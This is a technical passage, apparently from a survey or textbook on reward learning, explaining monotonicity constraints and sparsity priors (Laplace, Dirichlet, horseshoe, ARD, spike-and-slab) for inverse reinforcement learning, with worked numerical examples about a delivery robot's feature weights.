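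Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, assume that the utility of a user choosing between policies increases with every objective. Utility can still have several local peaks among the achievable policies, because gaining on one objective means losing on another. In a traffic project with the city of Amsterdam, they simulated 256 settings and scored each on 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths. Monotonicity let them discard 181 dominated settings, those that another setting beat, without asking any questions. They needed the judgement of the city's experts to choose among the remaining 75.

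Monotonicity has a different meaning in work on language models. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training on a preference for one response over another can make the preferred response less likely.

### Where linear rewards are too narrow

Suppose three routes have speed and clearance totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With non-negative weights that add up to one, the better of the two extreme routes is always worth at least 5, while the balanced route is worth 4. No linear reward with known signs can make the balanced route the best, although many people would choose it. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, give this as a reason to avoid linear utilities. They mainly use

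U = min( f₁/w₁, …, f_L/w_L ),

where the f's are the objectives and the w's are positive and add up to one. This utility never falls as an objective increases, and with equal weights it favours the balanced route. A robot could also alternate between the extreme routes and average (5, 5), but that only satisfies someone who cares about averages over many trips.

The minimum applies to totals, so it is not a sum of per-step rewards, and an ordinary MDP planner cannot maximise it. Nonlinearity within each step is easier to handle. If the reward at a step is f₁(φ₁) + … + fₖ(φₖ), with each fⱼ an increasing curve, a policy's value is still an expected sum of rewards. The robot can average the reward functions in its posterior and plan once, as before. The averaged reward still increases in each φⱼ, because an average of increasing curves is increasing.

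### Ordered levels and ordered weights

The simplest monotone model divides a feature into levels and constrains the order of their values. For clearance, the levels might be below 0.5 m, 0.5 to 1 m, 1 to 2 m, and above 2 m. Designers can encode them with three features that equal −1 when clearance is below 2 m, 1 m and 0.5 m respectively, and 0 otherwise. If the features' weights are a, b and c, the levels from roomiest to tightest are worth 0, −a, −(a + b) and −(a + b + c). Requiring a, b and c to be non-negative ensures that the reward never falls as clearance increases.

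This turns monotonicity into sign constraints on a linear reward. A soft sign prior on each step from one level to the next expresses the belief that the order probably holds. As before, coding the features as penalties avoids rewarding delay.

The order constraint corrects estimates that noise has put in the wrong order. Suppose the unconstrained estimates, from the tightest level to the roomiest, are −1.0, −0.3, −0.5 and 0, and the first three are independent and equally precise. Under a flat prior on the ordered values, the posterior mode puts both middle levels at −0.4. The posterior mean keeps them apart because it averages over all the possible values in which the roomier level is better.

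Market researchers have used such constraints for decades in conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each attribute of a product from their ratings, rankings or choices. The value of one level of an attribute is called its part-worth. *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into the Analysis of Conjoint Studies* (Allenby, Arora and Ginter, 1995) puts known orderings of part-worths into a Bayesian prior, such as the fact that people would rather pay less for the same product. It reports that the resulting estimates looked more plausible and predicted better than estimates made without the prior information. This evidence comes from human choices, but only between products and with no planning involved. The gain should be smaller when people's answers already put the levels in the right order, because the constraint then removes little of the posterior.

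SAS's software manual *The MCMC Procedure* gives a motorcycle example with both monotonicity and sign constraints. A truncated normal prior makes the part-worths of three price bands fall as the price rises, and makes the weight on a counterbalanced engine positive. In a 2024 survey by Sawtooth Software, a vendor of conjoint software, customers reported using such constraints in 30% of their choice studies over the previous year.

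Designers can also order the weights of different features, for example by requiring a collision to matter more than a minute's delay. They can enforce this by writing the collision weight as the delay weight plus a non-negative amount. Unlike a sign, this order depends on units, since a collision might matter more than a minute's delay but less than a month's. Fully ordering the weights is a strong assumption, because under a prior that treats five weights alike, any one ordering has a probability of only 1 in 120.

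Ozaki and colleagues collect similar information by asking people which objective they would most like to see improved in a given outcome. They treat the answer as noisy evidence that the utility has its steepest slope in that direction. In a linear reward, that feature would probably have the largest weight.

### Gaussian processes with known slopes

Levels create sudden jumps, and someone has to choose the cut-offs. A smooth alternative is to fix an increasing curve, such as the logarithm of clearance, and learn its weight. A sum of several increasing curves with non-negative weights can take more shapes and is still increasing.

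A Gaussian process leaves the shape still more open. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. It has no weight whose sign a designer could constrain, but its slopes are jointly normal with its values. Riihimäki and Vehtari (2010), in *Gaussian processes with monotonicity information*, used this fact to add virtual observations, which are made-up data points stating that the slope is positive at chosen places. For a reward R, a virtual observation at x multiplies the posterior by

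F( R′(x) / ν ),

where R′ is the slope, F is the standard normal cumulative distribution and ν sets the strictness. With ν = 0.1, a slope of −0.1 receives a factor of 0.16 and a slope of 0.1 receives 0.84. As ν approaches zero, the factor becomes a hard cut at zero slope. These factors are not normal curves, so Riihimäki and Vehtari use expectation propagation, an algorithm that replaces each one with a normal approximation and refines the approximations in turn.

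Checking slopes at a few points leaves the function unchecked between them. *Monotone Function Estimation for Computer Experiments* (2013) reports that the result need not be monotone everywhere, but that monotonicity is highly probable when there are enough well-placed points. In one dimension, *Automatic monotonicity detection for Gaussian Processes* (Siivola, Piironen and Vehtari, 2016) found that far fewer virtual points than data points were enough. Computation time grows with the cube of the total number of real and virtual points, and the number of points in a grid grows exponentially with the number of features. *Accelerating Experimental Design by Incorporating Experimenter Hunches* (2019) uses only about five points per monotone variable, whereas a full grid with five values for each of ten features would need nearly ten million.

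The constraint has the most influence where data are scarce. In a mortality data demonstration from the software toolbox GPstuff, requiring the death rate to increase with age changed the curve most at advanced ages, where there were few observations. This is useful for rewards, but it also makes the expected effect larger, as a hard constraint does for a poorly measured weight. If a slope has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one strict virtual observation raises its mean to 0.80. Two strict virtual observations where the slopes have a correlation of 0.5 raise both means to 0.90. Designers who add virtual observations to enforce a direction can therefore increase the expected effect unintentionally.

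Siivola and colleagues use virtual observations to test whether a relationship is monotone. They fit the model with positive slopes, with negative slopes and without any constraint, and compare how probable the data are under each. If the virtual observations were strict and the calculation exact, adding positive slopes would multiply the probability by their posterior probability in the unconstrained model. For a linear reward with the robot's evidence on clearance, that factor would be 0.655, which gives little reason to assert a positive slope and none to reject it.

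### Monotone Gaussian processes for preferences

Riihimäki and Vehtari developed their monotone Gaussian process for regression and classification. Ozaki and colleagues combined it with pairwise preferences to learn a utility over several objectives. They tested it on two benchmark problems with simulated users whose utilities were sums of increasing curves. The monotone Gaussian process did at least as well as the minimum formula, which was too simple for these users. Ozaki and colleagues warn that such a flexible model may need more answers from people.

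Zintgraf and colleagues tried two ways to give a Gaussian process the same information with less computation. The first starts from a prior mean that increases linearly and equally in every objective. The second adds virtual comparisons, in which each option shown to the user beats an imaginary option that is worst on every objective, but loses to one that is best on every objective. They tested both on simulated users with five objectives.

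Both methods found good options sooner than a model without the information. But when the linear mean remained throughout, performance eventually fell below that of the uninformed model. The virtual comparisons did not have this problem. The best combination kept the virtual comparisons and dropped the linear mean after the first few questions.

The likely reason is that the linear mean assumes linear utilities with equal weights as well as monotonicity, and most of these users did not have such utilities. The virtual comparisons follow from monotonicity alone, but they express it weakly because they do not directly order two options of middling quality. Every simulated user had a monotone utility, so the experiment could not show how much harm a false assumption of monotonicity does. The study with human participants used an uninformed prior mean and compared types of question, so it does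 not show how much monotonicity helps with real people.

### Monotone networks

A neural network is monotone if all its weights are non-negative and each unit's output increases with its input. With the usual rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x), such a network can only represent convex functions, whose slopes never decrease, so it can't represent a benefit from clearance that levels off. *Learning Policies through Quantile Regression* (2019) solves this problem by adding concave units.

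Other designs allow more freedom. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains an ordinary network with a penalty that encourages monotonicity, then uses optimisation to either prove the trained network monotone or reject it. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) looks for pairs of inputs in which raising one chosen feature lowers the output. If no chosen feature has such a pair, the network is monotone in all the chosen features together. The remaining features can have any effect.

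These networks come from supervised learning, except the one in the quantile method, which represents a policy. None of them models reward, and each gives a single function, so a Bayesian observer would still need a way to represent uncertainty about that function. Neural rewards are common, though. For example, *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) fits both a linear reward and a fully connected network to driving data.

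*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) applies monotonicity to the feature instead of the reward. To teach a robot arm about closeness to a laptop, a person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away, so closeness falls along the way. A recording of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs for training a network to measure closeness. The robot then learns from demonstrations or corrections how the feature affects the reward. This usually beat learning the whole reward from raw states, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

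### When the best value is in the middle

Monotonicity fails when a feature has an intermediate best value. People in a corridor may find a robot annoying at 0.5 metres per second, comfortable at 1.2 and alarming at 2. A linear model will give speed a positive weight if they compare only slow routes, and a negative weight if they compare only fast ones. Each weight fits the comparisons it was learned from, but neither describes the reward over the whole range.

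The usual fix is to change the feature. If the best speed is known to be 1.2, designers can replace speed v with −|v − 1.2|, which peaks at zero when v is 1.2 and falls on either side. Higher values of this new feature are always better, so a positive weight is correct again. The driving study just mentioned does this with features for the desired velocity, the desired lane and the lane centre. Shi and Knox also keep their rewards linear and put any curvature into the features, following an argument by Ng and Russell from 2000. A single distance treats being too fast and too slow as equally bad. Penalising the shortfall and the excess separately, each with its own non-negative weight, removes that assumption.

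If the best speed v⋆ is unknown, a quadratic reward can help to find it. Expanding −a(v − v⋆)² gives

2av⋆·v − a·v² − av⋆².

With v and −v² as features, both weights are positive whenever a and v⋆ are positive, and the best speed is the weight on v divided by twice the weight on −v². For example, weights of 2.4 and 1 give a best speed of 1.2. In a delivery, dropping the last term, a constant cost per step, would again reward delay. It is safer there to put a prior on v⋆ and compute −(v − v⋆)² for each candidate value.

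Cattin and Punj note that most attribute utilities in conjoint analysis have one of four shapes, and that quadratic functions and separate part-worths can represent all four, while a linear function can represent only three. The more flexible models need more data, so it helps to know which shape to expect. Sawtooth Software's *Using Constraints in CVA/HB* recommends order constraints only for attributes with an unambiguous order, and lists speed among its examples. Speed has such an order for a product such as a printer, but not for a robot moving among pedestrians.

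Whether speed has a best value also depends on which other features the designers have listed. Fast robots alarm people partly because they stop less reliably and make more noise. If braking distance and noise have their own features, more speed may always be better when those are held fixed. Syed and Schapire could treat speed as a feature to maximise because collisions and leaving the road had their own features. A courier who walks at a moderate pace may have a best speed or may simply be trading speed against effort, and we can't tell which from her pace alone.

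## Laplace and other continuous shrinkage priors

Giving braking distance and noise their own features makes it easier to state the sign of the weight on speed, but it also lengthens the list of features, some of which will have little effect on what people want. Sign constraints cannot express that a feature matters little, and they make the problem of irrelevant features worse, as the earlier example with twenty of them showed. A shrinkage prior puts most of its probability on weights near zero and leaves some for large weights. A continuous shrinkage prior does this with a density alone, so it gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero.

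### Sparse rewards and sparse weights

A reward is sparse if few states carry reward, whereas feature weights are sparse if few of them are non-zero. Suppose the delivery robot's building has 1,000 cells, half of them with blue floor. If people care only about floor colour, just one weight is non-zero but 500 cells carry reward. If there are instead twelve features, each indicating a hazard such as a wet patch in one cell, and people care about all of them, all twelve weights are non-zero but at most twelve cells carry reward.

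Ramachandran and Amir's Gaussian and Laplace priors apply to R(s) separately for each state, so they concern sparsity in the rewards. This is the same as sparsity in the weights only when each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

A belief that the weights are sparse can carry over to a new building, because "floor colour is irrelevant" means the same thing there. A belief that the rewards are sparse is more fragile, because in a task that never ends, adding 1 to the reward of every state makes a sparse reward dense without changing behaviour. A prior for sparse rewards therefore favours some rewards over others that would fit any demonstration equally well. This can be useful, but it is the designer's choice.

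### From the Laplace prior to the L1 penalty

The Laplace prior on a weight has the density

p(w) = (λ/2) exp(−λ|w|).

The factor λ/2 makes the density integrate to one. Ramachandran and Amir's printed version, exp(−|r|/2σ)/2σ, integrates to two. A constant factor doesn't affect the posterior, but the error leaves σ ambiguous. Matching the exponent gives λ = 1/(2σ), while matching the factor in front gives λ = 1/σ, which is twice the shrinkage.

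If the k weights have independent Laplace priors, the logarithm of the posterior is

log p(D | w) − λ(|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) + constant.

The most probable weights therefore maximise the log-likelihood minus λ times the L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In linear regression, this estimate is the lasso.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so some of these estimates are exactly zero. For a single weight w whose likelihood is a normal curve with centre m and standard error s, the slope of the log posterior at positive w is (m − w)/s² − λ, which is zero at w = m − λs². If m is positive but smaller than λs², the slope is negative for every positive w, and the peak is at zero. By symmetry, the most probable weight is m moved towards zero by λs², or exactly zero if that would cross zero. A normal prior has no kink and only multiplies m by a fraction, so it never turns a non-zero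 estimate into zero.

For the robot's clearance weight, m = 0.2 and s = 0.5. With λ = 1, the threshold λs² is 0.25, which is greater than m, so the most probable weight is exactly 0.

### Ng and Russell's algorithm

The L1 penalty entered IRL before the Bayesian version existed. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell considered an expert whose entire policy is known. Many rewards make a given policy optimal, so they looked for one that separates it clearly from the alternatives. Their linear programme maximises

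Σ [ Q(s, best action) − Q(s, next-best action) ] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over states, the expert's policy must be optimal, and no reward may exceed a fixed size. The penalty applies to the reward of each state, so it favours sparse rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, raising λ leaves fewer states with any reward.

Ramachandran and Amir state a theorem that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, this algorithm returns the reward with the highest posterior probability under a Laplace prior. The gaps in Q serve as the log-likelihood and the penalty serves as the log prior, so the original algorithm is a special case of Bayesian IRL that reports only the peak of the posterior.

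Ramachandran and Amir state without proof that Ng and Russell's programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, but this is not true for the likelihood they wrote down. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with rewards between −1 and 1, and the expert always goes to A and stays there. In each room, the gap in value between going to A and going to B is γ(R_A − R_B), so with a small λ Ng and Russell's programme returns R_A = 1 and R_B = −1. Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator of their likelihood as a constant, so the likelihood rises with Q⋆ itself. Raising the reward in B can never lower Q⋆, so the most probable reward for B is never negative. The theorem holds for a likelihood that is proportional to the exponential of the summed gaps and equals zero whenever the expert's policy is not optimal.

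### A sparse estimate from a posterior that is not sparse

The posterior density of the clearance weight peaks at zero, but roughly 80% of the probability lies more than 0.1 away from zero. Multiplying the likelihood by the Laplace prior gives part of a normal curve on each side of zero. The curve for positive weights is centred at 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the curve for negative weights is centred at 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. Positive weights have 63% of the probability and a mean of 0.38, while negative weights have 37% and a mean of −0.27, so the overall mean is about 0.14.

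The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore still uses clearance. If the speed weight is 1 and a small detour gains one unit of clearance but loses 0.1 units of speed, a robot that plans with the posterior mean takes the detour, while one that plans with the most probable weight does not. Since the posterior mean gives the lowest expected loss, a Bayesian designer who adopts a Laplace prior hoping to drop features will not drop any.

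More data do not make posterior samples sparse under a Laplace prior. Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021), in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*, simulated 400 observations from a linear model with ten coefficients, of which three were 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3 and the rest were zero. Under a Laplace prior, many of the ten posterior distributions peaked away from zero, and samples from the posterior were not sparse. Under a spike-and-slab prior, which assigns positive probability to exactly zero, the posteriors of the seven irrelevant coefficients had sharp spikes there. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard errors were about 0.025, and the smallest real effect was eight standard errors from zero. The sizes of the estimates should therefore have separated the two groups fairly well even under the Laplace prior. But that prior could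 not provide a useful probability that a coefficient was irrelevant, because under any continuous prior the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero is itself zero.

Combining a Laplace prior with a sign constraint gives the exponential prior. The most probable clearance weight remains at zero, but the posterior mean rises from 0.14 to 0.38. The exponential prior handles long lists of irrelevant features poorly. For the twenty irrelevant features in the earlier example, the posterior means average 0.36 at λ = 1 and 0.29 at λ = 2, compared with 0.45 under the flat prior. At λ = 1, a route with one more unit of each feature would still seem better by 7 units of reward.

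### Units and the rationality parameter

A Laplace prior's effect depends on the feature's units because the prior describes the size of the weight. If clearance is changed from metres to centimetres, the estimated weight becomes 0.002 per centimetre with a standard error of 0.005, and at λ = 1 the threshold falls to 0.000025. The most probable weight, which was zero in metres, is now 0.001975 per centimetre, or almost 0.20 per metre.

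Designers therefore need to put features on comparable scales before applying one λ to all of them. A sensible unit is how much a feature typically differs between the actions the robot will choose between. Scaling by a feature's spread in the recorded data is more convenient, but it makes the prior depend on which routes people happened to compare.

The rationality parameter β causes a similar problem, since the data determine only βw. Suppose the data give an estimate of 0.2 for βw, with a standard error of 0.5. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the most probable weight is zero, as before. If the designers assume β = 3 and keep λ = 1 for w, the rate for βw is 1/3 and the threshold drops to 0.083. The most probable βw is then 0.117, so w is about 0.04 and the feature stays in the reward.

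If an algorithm optimises β along with the weights, and β has a flat prior, the penalty no longer constrains the fit. Halving every weight and doubling β leaves the fit unchanged but halves the penalty, and the algorithm can repeat this indefinitely. Fixing β, or placing the prior on βw, prevents this problem.

### Normalised weights and the Dirichlet prior

Many methods fix the scale by requiring non-negative weights that add up to one, as MWAL does. The L1 norm is then 1 for every allowed set of weights, so the penalty is a constant and does nothing. (If the weights have a Euclidean length of one instead, the L1 norm ranges from 1 to √k, and the penalty still favours sparse weights.)

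To favour sparse weights that add up to one, designers can use a Dirichlet prior, with density proportional to

w₁ᵃ⁻¹ × w₂ᵃ⁻¹ × … × wₖᵃ⁻¹.

The concentration a determines how evenly the prior spreads the total weight across features. The density is uniform at a = 1, favours equal weights above 1, and favours putting most of the total on a few features below 1. Drawing k independent weights from a gamma prior with shape a and dividing each by their sum gives a Dirichlet draw.

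The expected sum of the squared weights is (a + 1)/(ka + 1), and its reciprocal is a rough count of the features that matter. For ten features (k = 10), the count is 9.2 at a = 10, 5.5 at a = 1 and 1.8 at a = 0.1.

A Dirichlet prior with concentration parameter a below 1 has infinite density wherever a weight is zero, so the posterior peaks there whatever the data are. Its most probable point is therefore not useful, and designers have to work with averages or samples from the posterior. The samples will contain many tiny weights but no exact zeros.

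*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dirichlet prior in a reward model for language models. It assumes that a person judging a response gives weights to several objectives, such as honesty and helpfulness, and that these weights depend on the prompt. One neural network takes the prompt as input and outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the weights. A second network outputs a normal distribution over features of the response. The training objective rewards correct predictions of which response is preferred and penalises both distributions for diverging from their priors.

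This is variational inference, a form of approximate Bayesian inference, because the networks output distributions that training fits to the posterior. It treats only the weights and features for each prompt as uncertain and uses point estimates for the networks' own parameters.

Liu and colleagues trained their model on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 annotations in which GPT-4 scored responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On a cleaned subset, its accuracy was 92.36%, compared with 88.98% for an ordinary reward model. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the Dirichlet prior, because the new model also has the normally distributed features and no experiment varies the prior alone. Liu and colleagues do not report the prior's concentration parameter, so the prior may not favour sparse weights.

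The weights were also trained to match the preferred response's scores, standardised and converted into proportions. Removing this signal caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, which is reassuring because the signal is questionable. A response can score highly on honesty even if honesty had no influence on the choice, for example when both responses were equally honest.

### The horseshoe and automatic relevance determination

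The Laplace prior uses one λ for every weight. A λ large enough to suppress irrelevant features also takes a sizeable amount off the relevant ones. The horseshoe prior avoids this by giving each weight its own scale:

wⱼ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τℓⱼ, and ℓⱼ has a half-Cauchy distribution.

The half-Cauchy is a distribution over positive numbers with a very long tail. The global scale τ pulls all the weights towards zero, but a large ℓⱼ lets an individual weight shrink less. The horseshoe is named after the shape of its prior on the fraction by which each estimate shrinks. When τ equals the standard error, that prior is U-shaped, with about 20% of its probability on fractions below 0.1 and about 20% above 0.9.

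Automatic relevance determination (ARD) also gives each weight a normal prior with its own variance. It sets the variances to the values that make the data most probable, instead of averaging over them. For a single weight with estimate m and standard error s, the chosen variance is m² − s², or zero if that is negative.

The table below applies four priors to the clearance weight, with a standard error of 0.5 throughout. The normal prior has the same variance as the Laplace prior.

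| Prior | Most probable weight, estimate 0.2 | Posterior mean, estimate 0.2 | Posterior mean, estimate 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1.41 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.67 |
| Laplace, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 2.75 |
| Horseshoe, τ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 | 2.83 |
| ARD | 0 | 0 | 2.92 |

The horseshoe shrinks the weak estimate more than the Laplace prior does and the strong estimate less. Its posterior mode is uninformative because the prior density is infinite at zero, so the posterior always peaks there. ARD goes further and removes the clearance feature completely. Once the prior variance is zero, the posterior puts all its probability on a clearance weight of zero, which is a far stronger conclusion than sixteen comparisons can support.

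The horseshoe's long tail can allow very large weights when the data are choices. If people always pick the roomier route, the likelihood keeps rising as the clearance weight grows, and only the prior limits it. The regularised horseshoe, which Hirsh and colleagues used to recover differential equations from measurements, limits the largest weights by giving them a normal prior with a chosen scale. In their ten-coefficient example, it gave sharper peaks at zero than the Laplace prior, but neither prior gives the coefficients inclusion probabilities.

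### Relevance in Gaussian process IRL

Relevance determination came to IRL in 2011, when Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, applied it to rewards that need not be linear. Their Gaussian process gives the rewards of two states with feature values x and x′ the covariance

v exp( −½ Σ Λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² ),

where v is the overall variance and Λⱼ is the relevance of feature j. If Λⱼ is zero, two states that differ only in feature j must have the same reward. If Λⱼ is large, a small difference in the feature allows very different rewards. This extends the idea of a zero weight to a reward of any shape.

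The method, GPIRL, chooses rewards for a limited set of states, infers the rest from the Gaussian process, and computes the probability of the demonstrations under a model related to the Boltzmann model. It then adjusts the rewards, v and the relevances together to maximize their joint probability. To encourage sparsity, it subtracts Σ log(Λⱼ + 1) from the log of that probability, where Λⱼ is the relevance of feature j. This penalty shrinks small relevances strongly and large ones only weakly, much as the horseshoe does for weights. Although its model is Bayesian, GPIRL returns point estimates, and it predicts rewards for new states using the Gaussian process's mean.

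In the main test, demonstrators moved around a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive near objects of two particular colours at once, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL found rewards that led to policies as good as those for the true reward. It still did well with twelve colours, where the 24 features were the distances to the nearest object of each inner or outer colour and only two of them affected the reward.

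Levine and colleagues also ran a linear method with and without a Laplace prior on its feature weights. The prior improved the results, but the method still performed worse than GPIRL. This is modest evidence for the Laplace prior, because no linear reward could have been correct.

In a driving simulator, the task was to go fast but not exceed twice the speed of traffic near a police vehicle. With discrete features, GPIRL was only slightly better than the other methods on the roads it was trained on but much better on new ones, which suggests that it had identified the right features. Levine and colleagues note that they chose tasks that were hard for linear methods, and that they would expect similar performance if good linear features were available. The experiments therefore do not separate the benefit of relevance determination from that of a nonlinear reward.

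### Penalties without a posterior

Some recent methods penalise complexity and return a single reward. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses an elastic net, which combines an L1 penalty with a penalty on squared values, to learn non-negative cost weights for a robot iteratively from one demonstration. The elastic net applies to the change in the weights at each step, so it favours changing a few weights at a time. It does not favour a sparse result, because every weight starts at 0.01 and one that never changes stays at that value. This penalty does not correspond to any fixed prior on the weights.

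The L1 term was also very weak. The penalty had coefficients of 10⁻⁶ on the absolute change and 10⁻² on half the squared change, so the squared term has the larger gradient for any change larger than 0.0001.

Mehrdad and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point that had to reach a target among one, four or five obstacles. The learned paths had true costs 1%, 19% and 13% higher than the best paths. On the four-obstacle task, adding the elastic net to a reduced version of the algorithm improved the paths, though some still hit obstacles. In the larger test, on a robot arm with 37 cost features, they omitted the elastic net and limited each weight to the range from 0 to 1. The learned path's cost was 14% higher than the best path's, compared with 18% for the next-best method. These results support the algorithm as a whole, but they do not show that sparsity helps when there are many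 features.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that change over time. They call their assumptions priors but express them as quantities to minimise, and they obtain a single reward rather than a distribution over rewards.

The first assumption is that the reward rarely changes. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a constant reward can explain the policy. Given the exact policy, this method provably finds the fewest possible reward changes.

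When the method has only demonstrations, it needs a lot of data because it estimates the probability of every action in every state at every time step. In a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five true changes, it found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 trajectories, 3.5 from a million, and all five from 8 million. With less data, it underestimated the number of changes, much as an L1 estimate is biased towards zero.

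Shehab and colleagues' second assumption is that a few unknown features generate the reward at every time. If each column of a matrix holds the rewards at one time, the matrix's rank is the smallest number of features that can generate them all. Minimising the rank is hard in general, so they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This works like an L1 penalty on the singular values, setting some to zero and so reducing the number of features.

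They tested this with two true features, one for a home location and one for water, and then used the learned reward in two altered grids. They scored each method by the log-likelihood it gave to behaviour that was optimal for the true reward, where higher is better. In a grid with added barriers, the true reward scored −1.250, their method −1.252, and an earlier method for changing rewards −1.355. In a grid with sticky cells, the scores were −1.222, −1.244 and −1.278, in the same order. The methods had learned from the expert's exact policy in the original grid, so the comparison tests how well the assumption selects among rewards that fit perfectly, but not how well it works with limited data.

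## Spike-and-slab priors and posterior sampling

A designer who doubts that floor colour matters can use a spike-and-slab prior to estimate the probability that its weight is exactly zero. The prior mixes a point mass at zero (the spike), for irrelevant features, with a spread-out distribution (the slab), for relevant ones. Continuous shrinkage priors cannot be used this way because they assign zero probability to a weight of exactly zero.

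### An indicator for each feature

The prior gives each feature an inclusion indicator zⱼ, which equals 1 if the feature is relevant and 0 if it is not:

q has a Beta(a, b) distribution,
zⱼ = 1 with probability q, independently for each feature,
wⱼ = 0 if zⱼ = 0, and wⱼ has the slab density g if zⱼ = 1.

Here q is the share of features that matter. The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a + b).

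Because q is unknown, evidence about whether some features are relevant changes the probability that the others are. If M of the other k − 1 features are relevant, the remaining feature has prior probability (a + M)/(a + b + k − 1) of being relevant. With twenty features and a = b = 1, this probability is 5% if none of the others are relevant and 52% if ten of them are.

*Robust Bayesian Nonparametric Variable Selection for Linear Regression* (2021) traces the spike-and-slab prior to Mitchell and Beauchamp's 1988 work on linear regression. Setting a = b = 1 makes every number of relevant features from 0 to k equally likely. With a = 1 and b = k + 1, another proposed setting, the expected number of relevant features is about one, however large k is. *Fast Exact Bayesian Inference for Sparse Signals in the Normal Sequence Model* (van Erven and Szabo, 2020) reports better estimates with the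 second setting in experiments on sparse signals. A designer who expects a quarter of the features to matter should choose a and b to reflect that.

### One weight by hand

Take the robot's clearance weight again, with an estimate of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.5. Let the slab be a standard normal and the prior odds of relevance be even.

If clearance is irrelevant, the estimate differs from zero only through sampling error, so it has a normal distribution with variance 0.25. If clearance is relevant, the variance of the true weight raises this to 1.25. The two densities at 0.2 are 0.737 and 0.351. Dividing the second by the first gives odds of 0.48 in favour of relevance, or an inclusion probability of 0.32. For an estimate of 1, the densities are 0.108 and 0.239, and the inclusion probability is 0.69.

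In general, for an estimate m with standard error s, the data multiply the prior odds of relevance by

B = √( s² / (s² + 1) ) × exp( m² / (2s²(s² + 1)) ).

Weak data provide little evidence for excluding a feature. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, clearance still has an inclusion probability of 0.31. If the standard error were 0.1, the same estimate would lower that probability to 0.09.

The inclusion probability also depends on the other features. Suppose clearance is one of twenty features, a = b = 1, and the other nineteen are known to be irrelevant. The prior odds are then 1 to 20, and an estimate of 1 gives an inclusion probability of 0.10 instead of 0.69. This protects against false discoveries when there are many features.

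The inclusion probability also depends on the width of the slab. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, an estimate of 1 gives an inclusion probability of 0.27, because the slab puts most of its probability on large weights that the data rule out. As the slab gets wider, the inclusion probability falls to zero whatever the estimate. A flat prior can therefore be used to estimate a weight but not to judge whether the feature matters. Designers need a slab that describes how large a relevant weight is likely to be, in the units they have chosen.

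### Adding a known sign

To combine sparsity with a sign constraint, designers can restrict the slab to positive weights. A standard normal slab becomes a half-normal, and the odds of relevance change by a factor of

2F( m / (s√(s² + 1)) ),

where F is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This is twice the probability that a relevant weight would be positive under the symmetric slab.

| Estimate | Inclusion probability, symmetric slab | Inclusion probability, positive slab | Posterior mean, symmetric slab | Posterior mean, positive slab |
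|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.69 | 0.14 | −0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Knowing the sign of a feature's weight affects whether we judge the feature relevant, although the sign itself is no evidence that the feature matters. With a symmetric slab, estimates of −1 and 1 support including clearance equally. If we are certain that the weight cannot be negative, we must attribute an estimate of −1 to noise. Such an estimate is more likely when the weight is zero than when it is positive, so it counts against including clearance.

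An estimate with the expected sign can at most double the odds that a feature is relevant, while one with the opposite sign can reduce them without limit. Designers who are mistaken about a sign may therefore grow more confident that an important feature is irrelevant.

A soft sign prior makes this mistake easier to detect. Suppose the prior probability that the clearance weight is positive, if clearance is relevant, is 0.9. After an estimate of −1, the posterior probability is 0.64 that clearance is irrelevant, 0.27 that its weight is negative and 0.09 that it is positive. The designers can see that a negative weight is three times as probable as a positive one, which the hard constraint would have hidden.

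### Averaging over subsets of features

With k features, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of relevant ones. The posterior probability of a set is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood averaged over the slab prior on its members' weights. A feature's inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the sets that contain it. *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) points out, for differential equations, that computing inclusion probabilities this way amounts to averaging over models.

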